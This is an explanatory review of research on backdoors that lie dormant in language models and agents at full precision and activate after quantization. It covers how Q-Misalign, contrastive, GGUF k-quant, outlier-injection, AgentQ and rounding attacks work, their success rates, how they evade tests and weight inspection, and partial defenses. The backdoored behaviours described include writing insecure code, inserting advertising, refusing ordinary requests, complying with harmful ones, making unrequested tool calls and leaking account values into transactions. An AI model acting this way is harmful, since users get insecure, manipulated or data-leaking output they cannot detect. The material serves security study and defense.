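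The second part is needed because the first specifies only what the model should avoid. With the first part alone, a model answered a harmful request with a row of question marks, which any tester would have noticed. Without the fourth part and the limits, the repair again carried over to the quantized model, which complied with none of the harmful requests.

Dong and colleagues attacked three chat models, the largest of which was Llama-2-7b-chat, with a separate attack for each of LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4. The attacked models complied with at most 6% of harmful requests at full precision and with 90% to 97% after quantization. The quantized models still complied with at least 95% when given a system prompt with safety instructions and three example answers. Quantization also lowered the attacked models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by 2 to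 8 points, compared with at most 1.4 points for the original models in 8 bits.

To make the attack more durable, Dong and colleagues compared two fine-tuned copies of the original model, one trained on harmless tasks and one on harmful ones. They then had the attack alter only the weights that had changed much more in the harmful copy. A user's own fine-tuning should mostly change the other weights and leave the backdoor intact.

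They fine-tuned attacked models on two general instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and measured how often the quantized versions complied with harmful requests:

| Model and attack | Before fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After Dolly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM2-Chat-1.8b, 2024 attack | 94% | 29% | 16% |
| InternLM2-Chat-1.8b, Q-Misalign | 92% | 65% | 41% |
| Gemma-1.1-2b, 2024 attack | 95% | 13% | 15% |
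| Gemma-1.1-2b, Q-Misalign | 94% | 53% | 56% |

Q-Misalign improves on the 2024 attack, but the improvement may not survive much fine-tuning. In a separate test, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the InternLM2 model on Alpaca for up to five passes through the data. After one pass, the rate was 78% for Q-Misalign and 44% for the 2024 attack. After two passes it was 24% and 14%, and after five it was 11% and 8%. A user who fine-tunes lightly would probably still have a dangerous model, but longer fine-tuning would remove most of the backdoor even if the user didn't know it was there.

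Dong and colleagues list as a limitation that Q-Misalign targets only one format at a time. They do not explain this limitation, and it isn't obvious why overlapping ranges would not work here too.

### Contrastive learning, which strengthens the injection

The attack by Song, Xu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, keeps the exact ranges and their overlap across formats but changes the training objective in both phases. The 2024 attack mostly trains the model toward the answers the attacker wants. Contrastive learning also trains it away from the opposite ones. Each training request comes with a harmful answer and a benign one, and the loss during injection is:

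max(0, α · *H* − β · *B* + *m*) + λ · *H*²

*H* and *B* are the cross-entropies of the harmful and the benign answer, so each is small when the model assigns that answer a high probability. The constants α, β and λ weight the terms. The first term falls to zero once the harmful answer is more likely than the benign one by a sufficient margin, *m*. The second term keeps raising the probability of the harmful answer, regardless of how likely the benign one is. The repair uses the same loss with *H* and *B* exchanged.

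Song and colleagues tested the terms separately in an advertising attack on Llama-3.2-1B. With only the first term in the injection, the quantized model never mentioned the brand. A model can satisfy that term by making both answers very unlikely, as long as the benign one is even less likely, and after that it learns nothing more. With only the second term, which resembles ordinary fine-tuning, the ASR was between 27% and 45%, depending on the format and the repair. With both terms, it was between 76% and 83%. Changing the terms in the repair made little difference, as expected if the ranges hold the quantized model fixed.

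This also explains why, in Song and colleagues' comparison of the three attacks, Q-Misalign's success rates were close to those of the 2024 attack for every behavior. Q-Misalign changes the repair but leaves the injection largely unchanged. The contrastive attack did much better on advertising and over-refusal. Dong and colleagues had not released their code for Q-Misalign, so Song and colleagues reimplemented its repair from the paper.

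In *ReQOR*, a paper about a defense, Seo, Park and Park (2026) reran all three attacks on four small models, three of which Song and colleagues had also used. The table gives the range of success rates after quantization. Each figure from Song and colleagues is for one model in one format, while each figure from Seo and colleagues is one model's average over the three formats.

| Behavior and source | 2024 attack | Q-Misalign | Contrastive attack |
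| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising, Song and colleagues | 19–35% | 18–36% | 65–92% |
| Advertising, Seo and colleagues | 16–38% | 17–34% | 55–99% |
| Over-refusal, Song and colleagues | 18–41% | 17–43% | 63–86% |
| Over-refusal, Seo and colleagues | 11–21% | 13–18% | 34–100% |
| Harmful requests, Song and colleagues | 71–94% | 71–94% | 86–98% |
| Harmful requests, Seo and colleagues | 82–89% | 78–85% | 88–92% |

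Both groups found that contrastive learning at least doubles the success rate for advertising in most cases and usually helps as much with over-refusal. They also found that it adds little for harmful requests, where the earlier attacks already worked most of the time. The large spread in the second group's over-refusal results comes from differences between models, with averages of 34% and 40% for two Qwen models but 95% for Llama-3.2-3B and 100% for Gemma-2-2b.

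Song and colleagues also reported that all three behaviors stayed hidden at full precision, with success rates below 5%. Converting the models from 32 to 16 bits did not activate them. Seo and colleagues had less success with the repair. Their contrastive versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 15% and 9% of harmful requests at full precision, while the versions with the 2024 attack complied with almost none. The repair failed outright on a version of Gemma-2-2b built for 8-bit quantization, which complied with 67% of harmful requests before quantization, and Seo and colleagues left it out of their averages. A stronger injection may leave more for the repair to undo within the same ranges, though neither group tested this directly.

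All three attacks depend on knowing the exact ranges, which limits them to simple rounding. *Widening the Gap* (2026) reports that earlier attacks consistently failed on more sophisticated methods, and that its own attack was the first to reliably compromise methods such as AWQ and GPTQ. When the scale depends on every weight in a block, as it can in optimization-based quantization, moving one weight can shift the ranges of all the others. An attacker can then work with approximate ranges or use a method that does not rely on ranges. *Widening the Gap* takes the second approach, planting very large weights in chosen blocks so that other weights there round to zero.

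## The 2025 attack on GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp and Ollama

In *Mind the Gap* (ICML 2025), Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker does not need exact ranges. Their attack lets each weight move a short way toward its rounded value and tolerates changes in some of the stored integers. It was the first attack on a widely used optimization-based quantization method, llama.cpp's k-quants, and it worked on a model with 8 billion weights.

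### How k-quants choose their scales

In a name such as Q4_K_M, the 4 is the number of bits, the K stands for k-quant, and the last letter (S, M or L) indicates how many layers get more than 4 bits. The software splits each weight matrix into superblocks of 256 weights and each superblock into sub-blocks. The 4- and 5-bit types have eight sub-blocks of 32 weights, and the 2-, 3- and 6-bit types have sixteen sub-blocks of 16 weights.

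Every sub-block has its own scale. In the 2-, 4- and 5-bit types, it also has an offset, which the software adds to each restored weight. The offset allows smaller steps between the restored values. In the four-weight block from the background section (0.70, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04), the 16 integers cover the range from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, although no weight is below −0.12. An offset of −0.12 narrows that range to the 0.82 between the smallest and largest weights, which reduces the step to about 0.055.

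The software searches for a good scale and offset for each sub-block:

1. It rounds the weights the simple way, with a scale and offset taken from the smallest and largest weights, and records the error.
2. It changes the scale slightly and rounds again, which may change some of the integers.
3. It calculates the scale and offset that fit the new integers best, and records the error again.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with other small changes and keeps the combination with the lowest error.

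Step 3 is a weighted linear regression. For weights *x*ᵢ with integers *q*ᵢ, it finds the scale *s* and offset *m* that minimize

Σ *w*ᵢ · (*x*ᵢ − (*q*ᵢ · *s* + *m*))²

The importance *w*ᵢ makes errors on large weights count for more. In the 6-bit type, for example, it is the square of the weight.

To save space, the software also quantizes the scales and offsets, this time by simple rounding. Modular's documentation page *block_Q4_K* gives a layout in which each sub-block's scale and offset take 6 bits each. All the sub-blocks in a superblock share two more 16-bit numbers, one that sets the step size for the scales and one for the offsets. With the 4-bit integers, this comes to 144 bytes for 256 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight. Finally, the software rounds the original weights again, using the scales and offsets restored from their quantized values.

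### Why exact ranges no longer work

The 2024 attack could compute exact ranges because only the largest weight set the scale, and the attacker held that weight fixed. In a k-quant, however, the scale depends on every weight in the sub-block.

Without an offset and with all weights equally important, the four-weight block from earlier has the integers 7, 3, −1 and 0, and the scale that fits them best is 0.1008. If the repair moves 0.31 to 0.27, as the exact range for simple rounding would allow, the integers stay the same but their best scale drops to 0.0988. This changes all the nonzero restored weights and moves the boundary between the integers 3 and 4 from 0.353 to 0.346. The safe range for one weight therefore depends on the values of all the others after the repair, and the search repeats this calculation for many candidate scales.

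Egashira and colleagues tried the older method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, fixing the largest and smallest weights in each block and using the ranges that would be exact under simple rounding. After the repair, the model inserted the attacker's brand name into 0.1% of its answers at both full precision and Q6_K, so the repair had removed the behavior from both versions. With their new method, the rate was 0.2% at full precision and 50.1% at Q6_K.

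### Ranges based on the rounding error

The new method first quantizes the harmful model and compares each weight with its restored value. During the repair, a weight may move only between its original and restored values, a range called the error-based interval. In the running example, the weight 0.31 has a restored value of 0.30, so it must stay between 0.30 and 0.31, while the weight 0.04 must stay between 0 and 0.04.

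Any such move brings the weight closer to its current restored value, so the existing integers and scale fit better. The search is therefore likely to select them again, but not certain to. In an example adapted from the paper, the weights −1 and 1 share the restored value 0. If the repair moves them to −0.2 and 0.4, both are closer to 0, but the shared value with the smallest squared error is now 0.1.

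To make such shifts rarer, the attacker freezes two groups of weights:

- The attacker freezes all the weights in any sub-block whose scale or offset determines one of the superblock's two shared numbers. If a shared number changed, it could alter every sub-block in the superblock.
- In the remaining sub-blocks, the attacker freezes only the largest and smallest weights, which set the starting point of the search.

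In the 3- and 6-bit types, this means 16 weights in one sub-block and two in each of the other 15, a total of 46 of the 256 weights. The repair can still adjust the other 82%. In the 4-bit type, it can adjust about 76%.

With the shared numbers fixed, a small shift in a sub-block's ideal scale often makes no difference, because the scale still rounds to the same 6-bit value. Egashira and colleagues checked this on Llama-3.1-8B by moving weights at random within their ranges. At 4 bits, 12% of the restored values changed, and at 6 bits fewer than 2% did. Most of the quantized model therefore matches the harmful one, whereas in the 2024 attack all of it did.

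Freezing turned out to be essential. The table shows how often the quantized Llama-3.1-8B inserted the brand name, depending on what the attacker froze:

| Format | Nothing | Largest and smallest weights | Sub-blocks behind the shared numbers | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q4_K_M | 4.7% | 9.2% | 50.1% | 78.1% |
| Q5_K_M | 1.7% | 3.1% | 32.3% | 84.6% |
| Q6_K | 57.1% | 65.2% | 65.8% | 80.5% |

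Most of the benefit at 4 and 5 bits comes from protecting the shared numbers. Q6_K depends less on freezing. Egashira and colleagues attribute this partly to its search, which is simpler because Q6_K has no offset. The 78.1% may be a copying error, because their main results give 86.9% for the same attack and 78.1% for Q3_K_M. The effect is very large with either figure.

### One model for nine formats

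A volunteer usually offers several k-quant types, and the attacker can't know which one a user will pick. As in the 2024 attack, the attacker can compute a range for each type and keep each weight within the overlap of those ranges. The nine types in the experiments use five bit-widths, so there are five ranges to combine.

Error-based ranges overlap little because each extends in only one direction from the original weight. For a weight of 0.31, simple rounding to 5 bits would give about 0.327, so the 5-bit range runs upward from 0.31, while the 4-bit range runs downward. The two meet only at 0.31, so the repair cannot move the weight at all. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 4.2% of the weights had any room to move within all five ranges. That is close to what chance would predict. If each range were equally likely to run up or down, all five would run the same way for one weight in 16, and some weights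 are frozen as well.

Egashira and colleagues therefore widen the short ranges, using the largest rounding error in the sub-block as a guide to how far a weight can safely move. A weight with a large error keeps its range. One with a medium error gets some extra room on the far side of its original value, and one with a small error gets room on both sides, because it probably sits near the middle of its safe region. The largest error in the four-weight block is 0.04, so full widening gives the weight 0.31 a range from 0.29 to 0.33, which now overlaps with the whole 5-bit range.

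For simple rounding with evenly spaced values, a widened range provably never extends beyond the exact one. There is no such proof for k-quants, and moving weights within widened ranges can change the restored values. Moderate widening gave 39% of the weights some room to move, and random moves changed at most 8% of the restored values in any format. Full widening gave 65% of the weights room but changed up to 27% of the restored values, which was too many for the advertising and over-refusal attacks to work. The insecure-code attack still worked.

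### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

The experiments used the same three behaviors as in 2024: insecure code, advertising and over-refusal. In the table, "one format" means the attacker built a separate model for each row, and "all nine" means the attack had to work in every format from a single released model. For secure code, a lower number is worse.

| Precision | Secure code, one format | Secure code, all nine | Brand name, one format | Brand name, all nine | Refusals, one format | Refusals, all nine |
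| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision | 99.7–100% | 100% | 0.6–0.7% | 0.9% | 1.4–1.7% | 1.6% |
| Q2_K | 19.9% | 23.1% | 48.5% | 25.1% | 29.3% | 26.6% |
| Q3_K_M | 13.5% | 27.3% | 78.1% | 57.9% | 25.3% | 24.6% |
| Q4_K_M | 20.0% | 36.1% | 86.9% | 77.1% | 24.2% | 23.4% |
| Q5_K_M | 17.9% | 32.6% | 84.6% | 82.7% | 21.7% | 22.1% |
| Q6_K | 19.0% | 30.8% | 80.5% | 55.9% | 25.9% | 23.5% |

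For the model aimed at Q4_K_M, the share of secure code fell from 99.9% at full precision to 20.0% after quantization. The share of answers containing the brand name rose from 0.6% to 86.9%, and the refusal rate rose from 1.4% to 24.2%.

The original Llama-3.1-8B wrote secure code 71.5% of the time at full precision and 70.1% at Q4_K_M, so quantizing to Q4_K_M barely reduced security by itself. At Q2_K, the original's figure was 47.0%, so part of the drop in that row may be ordinary damage from 2-bit rounding. Standard tests would not have exposed the attack, because at Q4_K_M the model that wrote insecure code solved 36.5% of the HumanEval programming tasks, compared with 32.4% for the original.

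Covering all nine formats made the insecure-code attack somewhat weaker and the advertising attack much weaker in some formats, but it hardly affected refusals. Models built for every format at once still produced the gaps between full precision and a quantized version that Egashira and colleagues report in their abstract: 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for advertising and 30.1 for refusals. Those gaps are for S and L types that the table leaves out.

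The refusal rate is low in every format, as it was in the 2024 attack. This again suggests that the injection is the weak step. The contrastive injection described in the previous section might raise the rate here too, since injection does not depend on the quantizer.

The attack works poorly when quantization alone breaks the model. The original Qwen2.5-3B solves 44% of programming tasks at full precision, but only about 7% at Q3_K_M and none at Q2_K. The attacked version also solved none at Q2_K, and its output counted as 100% secure, presumably because it contained no working code. At Q4_K_M, where the original still works, the attacked model wrote secure code only 9.1% of the time.

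### Removing safety training from chat models

Egashira and colleagues also tested whether quantization could undo a chat model's safety training, as Q-Misalign does under simple rounding. They used harmful requests that each came with a compliant answer and a refusal. The injection trained the model on the compliant answers and the repair trained it on the refusals, with ordinary requests mixed in both times so that the model stayed useful. They then sent each model 300 other harmful requests and counted the answers that a judge rated 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of harmfulness:

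| Chat model | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, Q4_K_M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.0% | 4.3% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.3% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.7% | 14.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.0% | 8.0% | 93.7% |

Before quantization, both attacked Llama models looked safer than the originals. The attacked Qwen models looked two to four points less safe, a difference that would probably not worry anyone. Quantizing the attacked models changed their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than 1.5 points.

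### Where the attack is weaker

An error-based range covers only part of the range in which a weight can move without changing its quantized value. Egashira and colleagues compared error-based ranges with exact ones for formats that use simple rounding, where exact ranges exist. The error-based ranges were three to four times narrower on average. This is roughly as expected, because a weight that could lie anywhere within a rounding step is on average a quarter of a step from the middle.

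Narrower ranges leave less room for the repair. In an insecure-code attack on Qwen2.5-3B through LLM.int8(), the full-precision model wrote secure code 87.9% of the time with exact ranges and 73.5% with error-based ones. That is still above the original model's 69.3%, so the attacker loses little. K-quant ranges are not especially narrow. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average error-based range for the 4-bit type was 0.00058 wide, versus 0.00035 for the exact range under LLM.int8().

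The method carried over only partly to two other optimization-based quantizers. HQQ, short for half-quadratic quantization, uses only the weights, while GPTQ also uses calibration data. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 4 bits were:

| Quantizer | Secure code, full precision | Secure code, quantized | Brand name, full precision | Brand name, quantized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GGUF k-quant | 89.2% | 12.5% | 0.3% | 40.2% |
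| HQQ | 88.4% | 13.0% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| GPTQ | 96.0% | 42.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

The advertising attack failed on both HQQ and GPTQ, but the insecure-code attack worked about as well on HQQ as on GGUF and still had a large effect on GPTQ. Unlike advertising, insecure code also survived full widening, so it may simply tolerate more changes to the weights. *Widening the Gap* states that earlier attacks consistently failed on such quantizers, which fits the advertising results better than the insecure-code results.

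Adding random noise to the weights before quantizing restored the original level of code security, but the right amount of noise differed between models.

There is little independent evidence on how easily others can reproduce the attack. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) ran the published code on a model with half a billion weights and did not get a working attack. They call the run preliminary, and the model was smaller than any that Egashira and colleagues attacked.

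### Innocent re-uploaders

This attack requires only the original publisher to be dishonest. The volunteer who converts and re-uploads the model has no connection to the attacker and uses unmodified software. A dishonest volunteer could carry out a different attack by tampering with the GGUF file directly, including its chat template (the text that formats a conversation for the model).

Many people could be exposed. Patodiya cites an internet-wide scan that found 155,423 publicly reachable copies of Ollama, not counting private ones. Much of the distribution goes through one company, Hugging Face, which llama.cpp has merged into. According to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), Hugging Face increasingly shapes how people find, convert and run open models.

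The attacker has to guess what the volunteer will do, and volunteers do not always use the standard settings. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. In 62 of them, the file they checked recorded the use of an importance matrix, a set of calibration statistics that changes which errors count most in the scale search. Egashira and colleagues modeled k-quants that calculate importance from the weights alone, so it isn't clear how well their attack would work when an importance matrix is used. One popular uploader also gave some parts of a model more bits than the standard Q4_K_M recipe does. An attack prepared for all five bit-widths would be more likely to survive that change than one prepared for Q4_K_M alone.

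The volunteer's computer matters much less. Liu and Tsai found that building llama.cpp for a different type of processor can change the quantized file, but this affected only 0.22% of the weights in the 4-bit model they measured. The attack on Llama-3.1-8B worked even though ordinary changes to the weights within their 4-bit ranges could alter about 12% of the restored values.

Rebuilding a file from the published weights is a good way to catch a volunteer who has tampered with it, but this is difficult because none of the 198 repositories recorded the full software environment. Liu and Tsai worked out the missing details themselves and reproduced seven of eight files from four repositories exactly. But they point out that this check cannot detect the attack in *Mind the Gap*, because the volunteer quantizes the model honestly and anyone who repeats the conversion correctly will get the same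 harmful file.

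## Attacks on calibrated quantization and on tool-using agents

An attacker can run the k-quant search before publishing, but cannot know what sample data a user will pick for a calibrated method. Attacks that keep each weight in a safe range mostly failed against calibrated methods. *Widening the Gap* (ICML 2026) instead uses outlier injection, which needs no safe ranges. Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, kept the safe ranges but targeted agents that call tools rather than models that write text.

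### How calibration moves the rounding boundaries

After GPTQ rounds each column of weights, it adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded to cancel the rounding error, as measured on the calibration data. In the four-weight block (0.70, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04, with a scale of 0.1), suppose that the second and third weights always receive the same input. GPTQ rounds 0.31 down to 0.30 and adds the missing 0.01 to the third weight, which changes from −0.12 to −0.11 and then becomes the integer −1.

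Suppose an attacker's repair has moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.26, which is safe under simple rounding. GPTQ still stores it as 0.30, which is now 0.04 too high. To compensate, GPTQ lowers the third weight to −0.16, which rounds to the integer −2, so that weight's integer changes even though the repair never touched it.

In a small experiment, Liu and Yan found that this was enough to defeat their attack, which had a 0% success rate under GPTQ. The harmful model from the injection phase still misbehaved after GPTQ, so GPTQ does not remove harmful behavior in general. The attack failed because GPTQ did not preserve the integers the repaired model depended on.

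AWQ multiplies the weights that are applied to large inputs by a factor before rounding them. If it doubles 0.31 to 0.62, the stored integer is 6, and halving the result gives 0.30. The weight's safe range is now 0.275 to 0.325, half as wide as before. An attacker who expected simple rounding and moved the weight to 0.26 would have changed the integer to 5. But once the factors are fixed, AWQ rounds each weight independently, so an attacker who can predict the factors can calculate the safe ranges. Liu and Yan's attack succeeded 87% of the time under AWQ, which suggests that AWQ hinders attackers much less than GPTQ does.

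I-quants are llama.cpp's GGUF formats for very small files. Most of them store a group of weights together as one entry from a fixed table of patterns. A weight's stored value therefore depends on the rest of its group, so a range for a single weight means little. The software usually picks the entries with an importance matrix, the calibration statistics mentioned in the previous section, and the attacker doesn't know which statistics the user will have.

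### One large weight that zeroes its neighbors

*Widening the Gap* exploits a weakness that these methods share with simple rounding: a very large weight, or outlier, stretches the scale for its whole block. In the running block, the attacker changes 0.70 to 7.0:

| Original weight | Stored integer (scale 0.1) | Restored weight | Weight with outlier | Stored integer (scale 1.0) | Restored weight |
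| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 7.0 |
| 0.31 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.12 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

A weight rounds to zero when it is smaller than half a step. With *b* bits and a largest magnitude of *M*, this means

|*w*| < *M* / (2 · (2^(*b*−1) − 1))

At 4 bits the limit is *M*/14, so an outlier of 7.0 removes every weight below 0.5. At 8 bits it is *M*/254, and removing the weight 0.31 would take an outlier of about 79. The attack should therefore be easier against formats with fewer bits.

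Calibration does little to prevent this. Even if GPTQ added each weight's whole rounding error to the next weight, −0.12 would become 0.19 and 0.04 would become 0.23, and both would still round to zero. In a longer block, the accumulated error could make a weight round to 1, but most would still round to 0. AWQ could keep 0.31 from rounding to zero by multiplying it by more than 1.6, but a larger outlier would make even the scaled weight round to zero. A quantizer could also clip the outlier to get a smaller step, but the block's largest weight would then have a very large error.

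The attacker no longer needs to know exactly how the user's quantizer will round each weight, only which weights it will round to zero. Quantization then in effect prunes weights that the attacker has chosen.

This collapse can expose harmful behavior if the weights that disappear were suppressing it. With the inputs 1, 1, 1 and 2 from the background section, the three small weights together add 0.27 to the neuron's output. Suppose the rest of the network pushes toward a harmful answer and contributions like this one push back. The full-precision model behaves well, but quantization removes the contributions that opposed the harmful answer. The low-rank backdoor of Evans and Tanner worked in a similar way.

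The outlier also creates a problem for the attacker. It adds 7.0 to the neuron's output where the original weight added 0.70, so the attacker has to adjust the rest of the model to compensate or the full-precision version will stop working. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, describes outlier injection as needing four specialized, interdependent training steps. It also reuses an outlier-injected model as the starting point for an attack that combines several transformations.

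### How well outlier injection works and whether it is visible

*Widening the Gap* reports high success rates in three attack scenarios against AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF I-quants. Liu and Yan's result on AWQ and the insecure-code result on GPTQ in *Mind the Gap* show that range-based attacks can also have some success against those two methods.

Seo and colleagues independently tested outlier injection on three combinations of model and harmful behavior, one of them with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The attack success rate averaged 0% at 16 bits and 68.2% after quantization, but this average covers only the eight setups in which the attack worked, so it overstates the attack's reliability. The tests apparently used the simple-rounding formats from the rest of their paper. If so, they confirm the mechanism but not that it works against AWQ or GPTQ.

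Ordinary quality tests would not have exposed these models. Quantization lowered their average score from 64.5% to 63.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 53.0% to 52.4% on TruthfulQA.

Adding random noise to the weights, which had worked well against the range-based attacks, lowered the success rate only to 58.7%, because a change of 0.001 can move a weight only across a nearby rounding boundary. The weight of 0.31 in the example is far from the boundary at 0.5, so it rounds to zero with or without the noise. Adjusting the rounding decisions does not help much either, because the only other choice is 1.0, which is even further from 0.31.

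The outliers should be easier to find by inspection than the tiny changes of a range-based attack. A user could compare the largest weight in each block with the typical one, or count how many weights become zero after quantization. In the example, the largest weight is more than 20 times the next largest, and three of the four restored weights are zero. It isn't clear how reliable either check would be on a real model, because ordinary language models also contain some very large weights. The user would need to know what is normal for that model, and an attacker could use the smallest outliers that still make the attack work.

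### AgentQ and why the 2024 attack broke agents

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as web search or a payment system. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, which other software executes. People often run these agents on their own hardware, so they commonly quantize the models.

Liu and Yan trained agents to do one of three things after quantization when an input trigger is present:

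- In the tool-selection attack, the agent calls a diagnostic tool that the user never asked for.
- In the argument attack, the agent makes the right call but copies an identifier from the prompt into one of its arguments.
- In the advertising attack, the agent recommends Expedia or United when the user's request mentions that company.

They first tried the 2024 attack on Qwen3.5-4B. The quantized agent showed the attacker's behavior 93% to 100% of the time, but it also made about five tool calls on average for ordinary requests that needed one. A user would probably have stopped using it, and software that checks the format of tool calls would have rejected much of its output.

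Training the model during the repair to make proper calls did not help. With this training, it made exactly the right call 30% as often as the original model, compared with 31% without it. The repair cannot change the quantized model, so any damage from the injection remains.

AgentQ therefore changes the injection by training a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that can change each weight matrix only in a limited number of directions, and merging it into the weights. Earlier research had found that decisions about tool use occur mainly in a model's middle layers. AgentQ places the adapter in the front and middle layers and leaves the last third untouched, because changes there did the most damage to tool calls. The repair uses the overlapping ranges for LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, as in the 2024 work, but like the injection, it adjusts only some of the layers.

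Restricting the adapters to certain layers accounts for much of the improvement. The quantized Qwen3.5-4B kept 93% of the original's accuracy at choosing tools with AgentQ, compared with 69% when every layer had an adapter. The attack succeeded every time in both cases. AgentQ still impairs ordinary use. The quantized model made exactly the right call 0.73 times as often as the original and made too many calls on 22% of requests, so a careful comparison with a clean quantized model could reveal a problem.

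### Results on six agents

Liu and Yan tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 and three of Hammer2.1, a family trained specifically for tool calls. The first two attacks used xLAM, a dataset of 60,000 tool-calling tasks, and the third used travel tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. No agent showed the attacker's behavior at full precision. The table gives the success rates after quantization and, in the last column, accuracy at choosing tools on ordinary requests as a share of the original model's:

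| Model | Tool selection | Argument | Advertising | Ordinary tool choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 98% | 100% | 76% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94% | 100% | 89% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Hammer2.1-1.5B | 82% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| Hammer2.1-3B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 92% | 87% | 79% | 71% |

Each success rate is for whichever of the three formats gave the highest figure, so the attack may be weaker in the other two. That format varied from case to case, with no obvious pattern. The figures are also not entirely consistent. For tool selection on Qwen3.5-4B, the main results give 94% as the maximum over all formats, but two other tests in the paper give 100%. The advertising results are based on only 18 test requests with a trigger.

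The trigger does not have to appear word for word. On Hammer2.1-1.5B, rewriting the whole sentence around it lowered the attack's success rate from 90% to 79% for tool selection and from 93% to 78% for arguments. Someone testing the full-precision agent would see no sign of the backdoor, even if they used the trigger phrase.

Inspecting the weights did not expose the attack. About 1.9% of the weights lay close to a rounding boundary in both the clean and the attacked models. Kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a model has more extreme weights, was also nearly the same, at 3.50 and 3.49, so a check that might catch outlier injection would miss AgentQ. Comparing the weights with a trusted original would show a difference, but the difference would look like ordinary fine-tuning.

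The largest agent Liu and Yan tested had 9 billion weights, and they did not test GGUF formats. The attacker also has to guess the name and format of a tool the victim's agent will have, which is easier for generic tools, such as ones that record diagnostics, than for a company's own.

### A wrong answer compared with a wrong action

A person can ignore a quantized chatbot's recommendation of McDonald's, but software may execute an agent's tool call before anyone has looked at it. Liu and Yan's cases show that the harm depends heavily on the tool.

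In the first case, the same 9-billion-parameter model ran on two servers, one at 16 bits and one in NF4. Each agent had three ordinary tools and the diagnostic tool. The user asked for the return on a $1,000 deposit at 5% interest over five years. The 16-bit agent called the investment calculator and stopped. The NF4 agent made the same call and then called the diagnostic tool nine times with made-up identifiers. It did this in all ten runs, although the request contained no trigger.

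That result contradicts the benchmark, where none of the six agents called the diagnostic tool without the trigger. Liu and Yan explain that the benchmark left the diagnostic tool out of the tool lists for ordinary requests, whereas a real agent usually has all its tools available for every request. The attack is therefore more dangerous than the benchmark indicated, since it may not need the trigger, but also much easier to notice. Anyone who ran the quantized agent once with its real tools and read the log would have seen nine unexplained calls.

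The trigger can also arrive in something the agent reads, such as a web page. In one test on Qwen3.5-9B, a trigger hidden in a tool's result activated the attack in all 30 runs after quantization and in none at full precision. When the result contained no trigger, the quantized agent behaved normally in all 30 runs. But in the case study, where the user asked for a summary of facts about Mars, the NF4 agent called the diagnostic tool in all ten runs even when the search result was clean. Liu and Yan do not explain the difference, so it is unclear how well the trigger controls the behavior in practice.

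The diagnostic calls did little harm in themselves, because the identifiers were invented. In the more serious banking case, the quantized agent copied a live account value from an attacker-controlled memo into an outgoing scheduled transaction, which would disclose it to the recipient. This happened in all 20 attempts for each secret, but in none of 100 attempts at full precision. The agent read the value with one tool and sent it with another, which a model that only writes text cannot do by itself. These were simulations, and no call reached an outside system.

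The difference between answers and actions is one of degree. AgentQ's advertising attack still produces a recommendation for a person to read, and insecure code from a chatbot can do serious damage if somebody runs it without reading it. If an agent must ask for approval before each payment, a user who checks the details can stop a bad one.

Checking only the format of a tool call does not stop every attack. When Liu and Yan forced the agent backdoored with the older 2024 attack to use a fixed output format, the unwanted diagnostic calls fell from 100% to 0%. The argument attack still succeeded every time, because the call was valid and only a value inside it was wrong.

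## Backdoors added by the tool or file that does the conversion

In the attacks described so far, the attacker published a backdoored model and an untampered tool converted it. In the attacks in this section, a developer publishes a clean full-precision model, and the attacker controls the quantizer, the compiler or the converted file. The attacker does not have to train a model or guess which quantizer the user will choose, and can target models from widely trusted developers. However, repeating the conversion with an untampered tool can expose the attack, because the result will differ from the attacker's version. This check does not work on a file that an innocent re-uploader made from a backdoored model, because the two conversions would match.

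Testing the full-precision model cannot reveal the backdoor, because that model doesn't contain it. Digital signatures don't help much either. Some developers sign their releases so users can confirm that nobody has altered them, but the signature covers the original weights, not a quantized file that someone else makes from them. The person who quantized the model could sign the result too, but a dishonest quantizer can sign a backdoored file, and as Liu and Tsai point out, the signature proves only who made it.

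The attacker may not need to tamper with the converter. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), the attacker tampers with neither the base model nor the quantizer, and instead puts the backdoor in a LoRA adapter that the user adds. Quantizing the base model activates the backdoor.

### Rounding weights in the attacker's favor

A quantizer normally rounds each weight to the nearest allowed value, but it could also round to the allowed value on the other side. In the four-weight block (0.70, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04, with a scale of 0.1), 0.31 can become 3 or 4, −0.12 can become −2 or −1, and 0.04 can become 0 or 1. Some legitimate quantizers use this choice to improve accuracy. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to create a backdoor, in an attack called QuRA.

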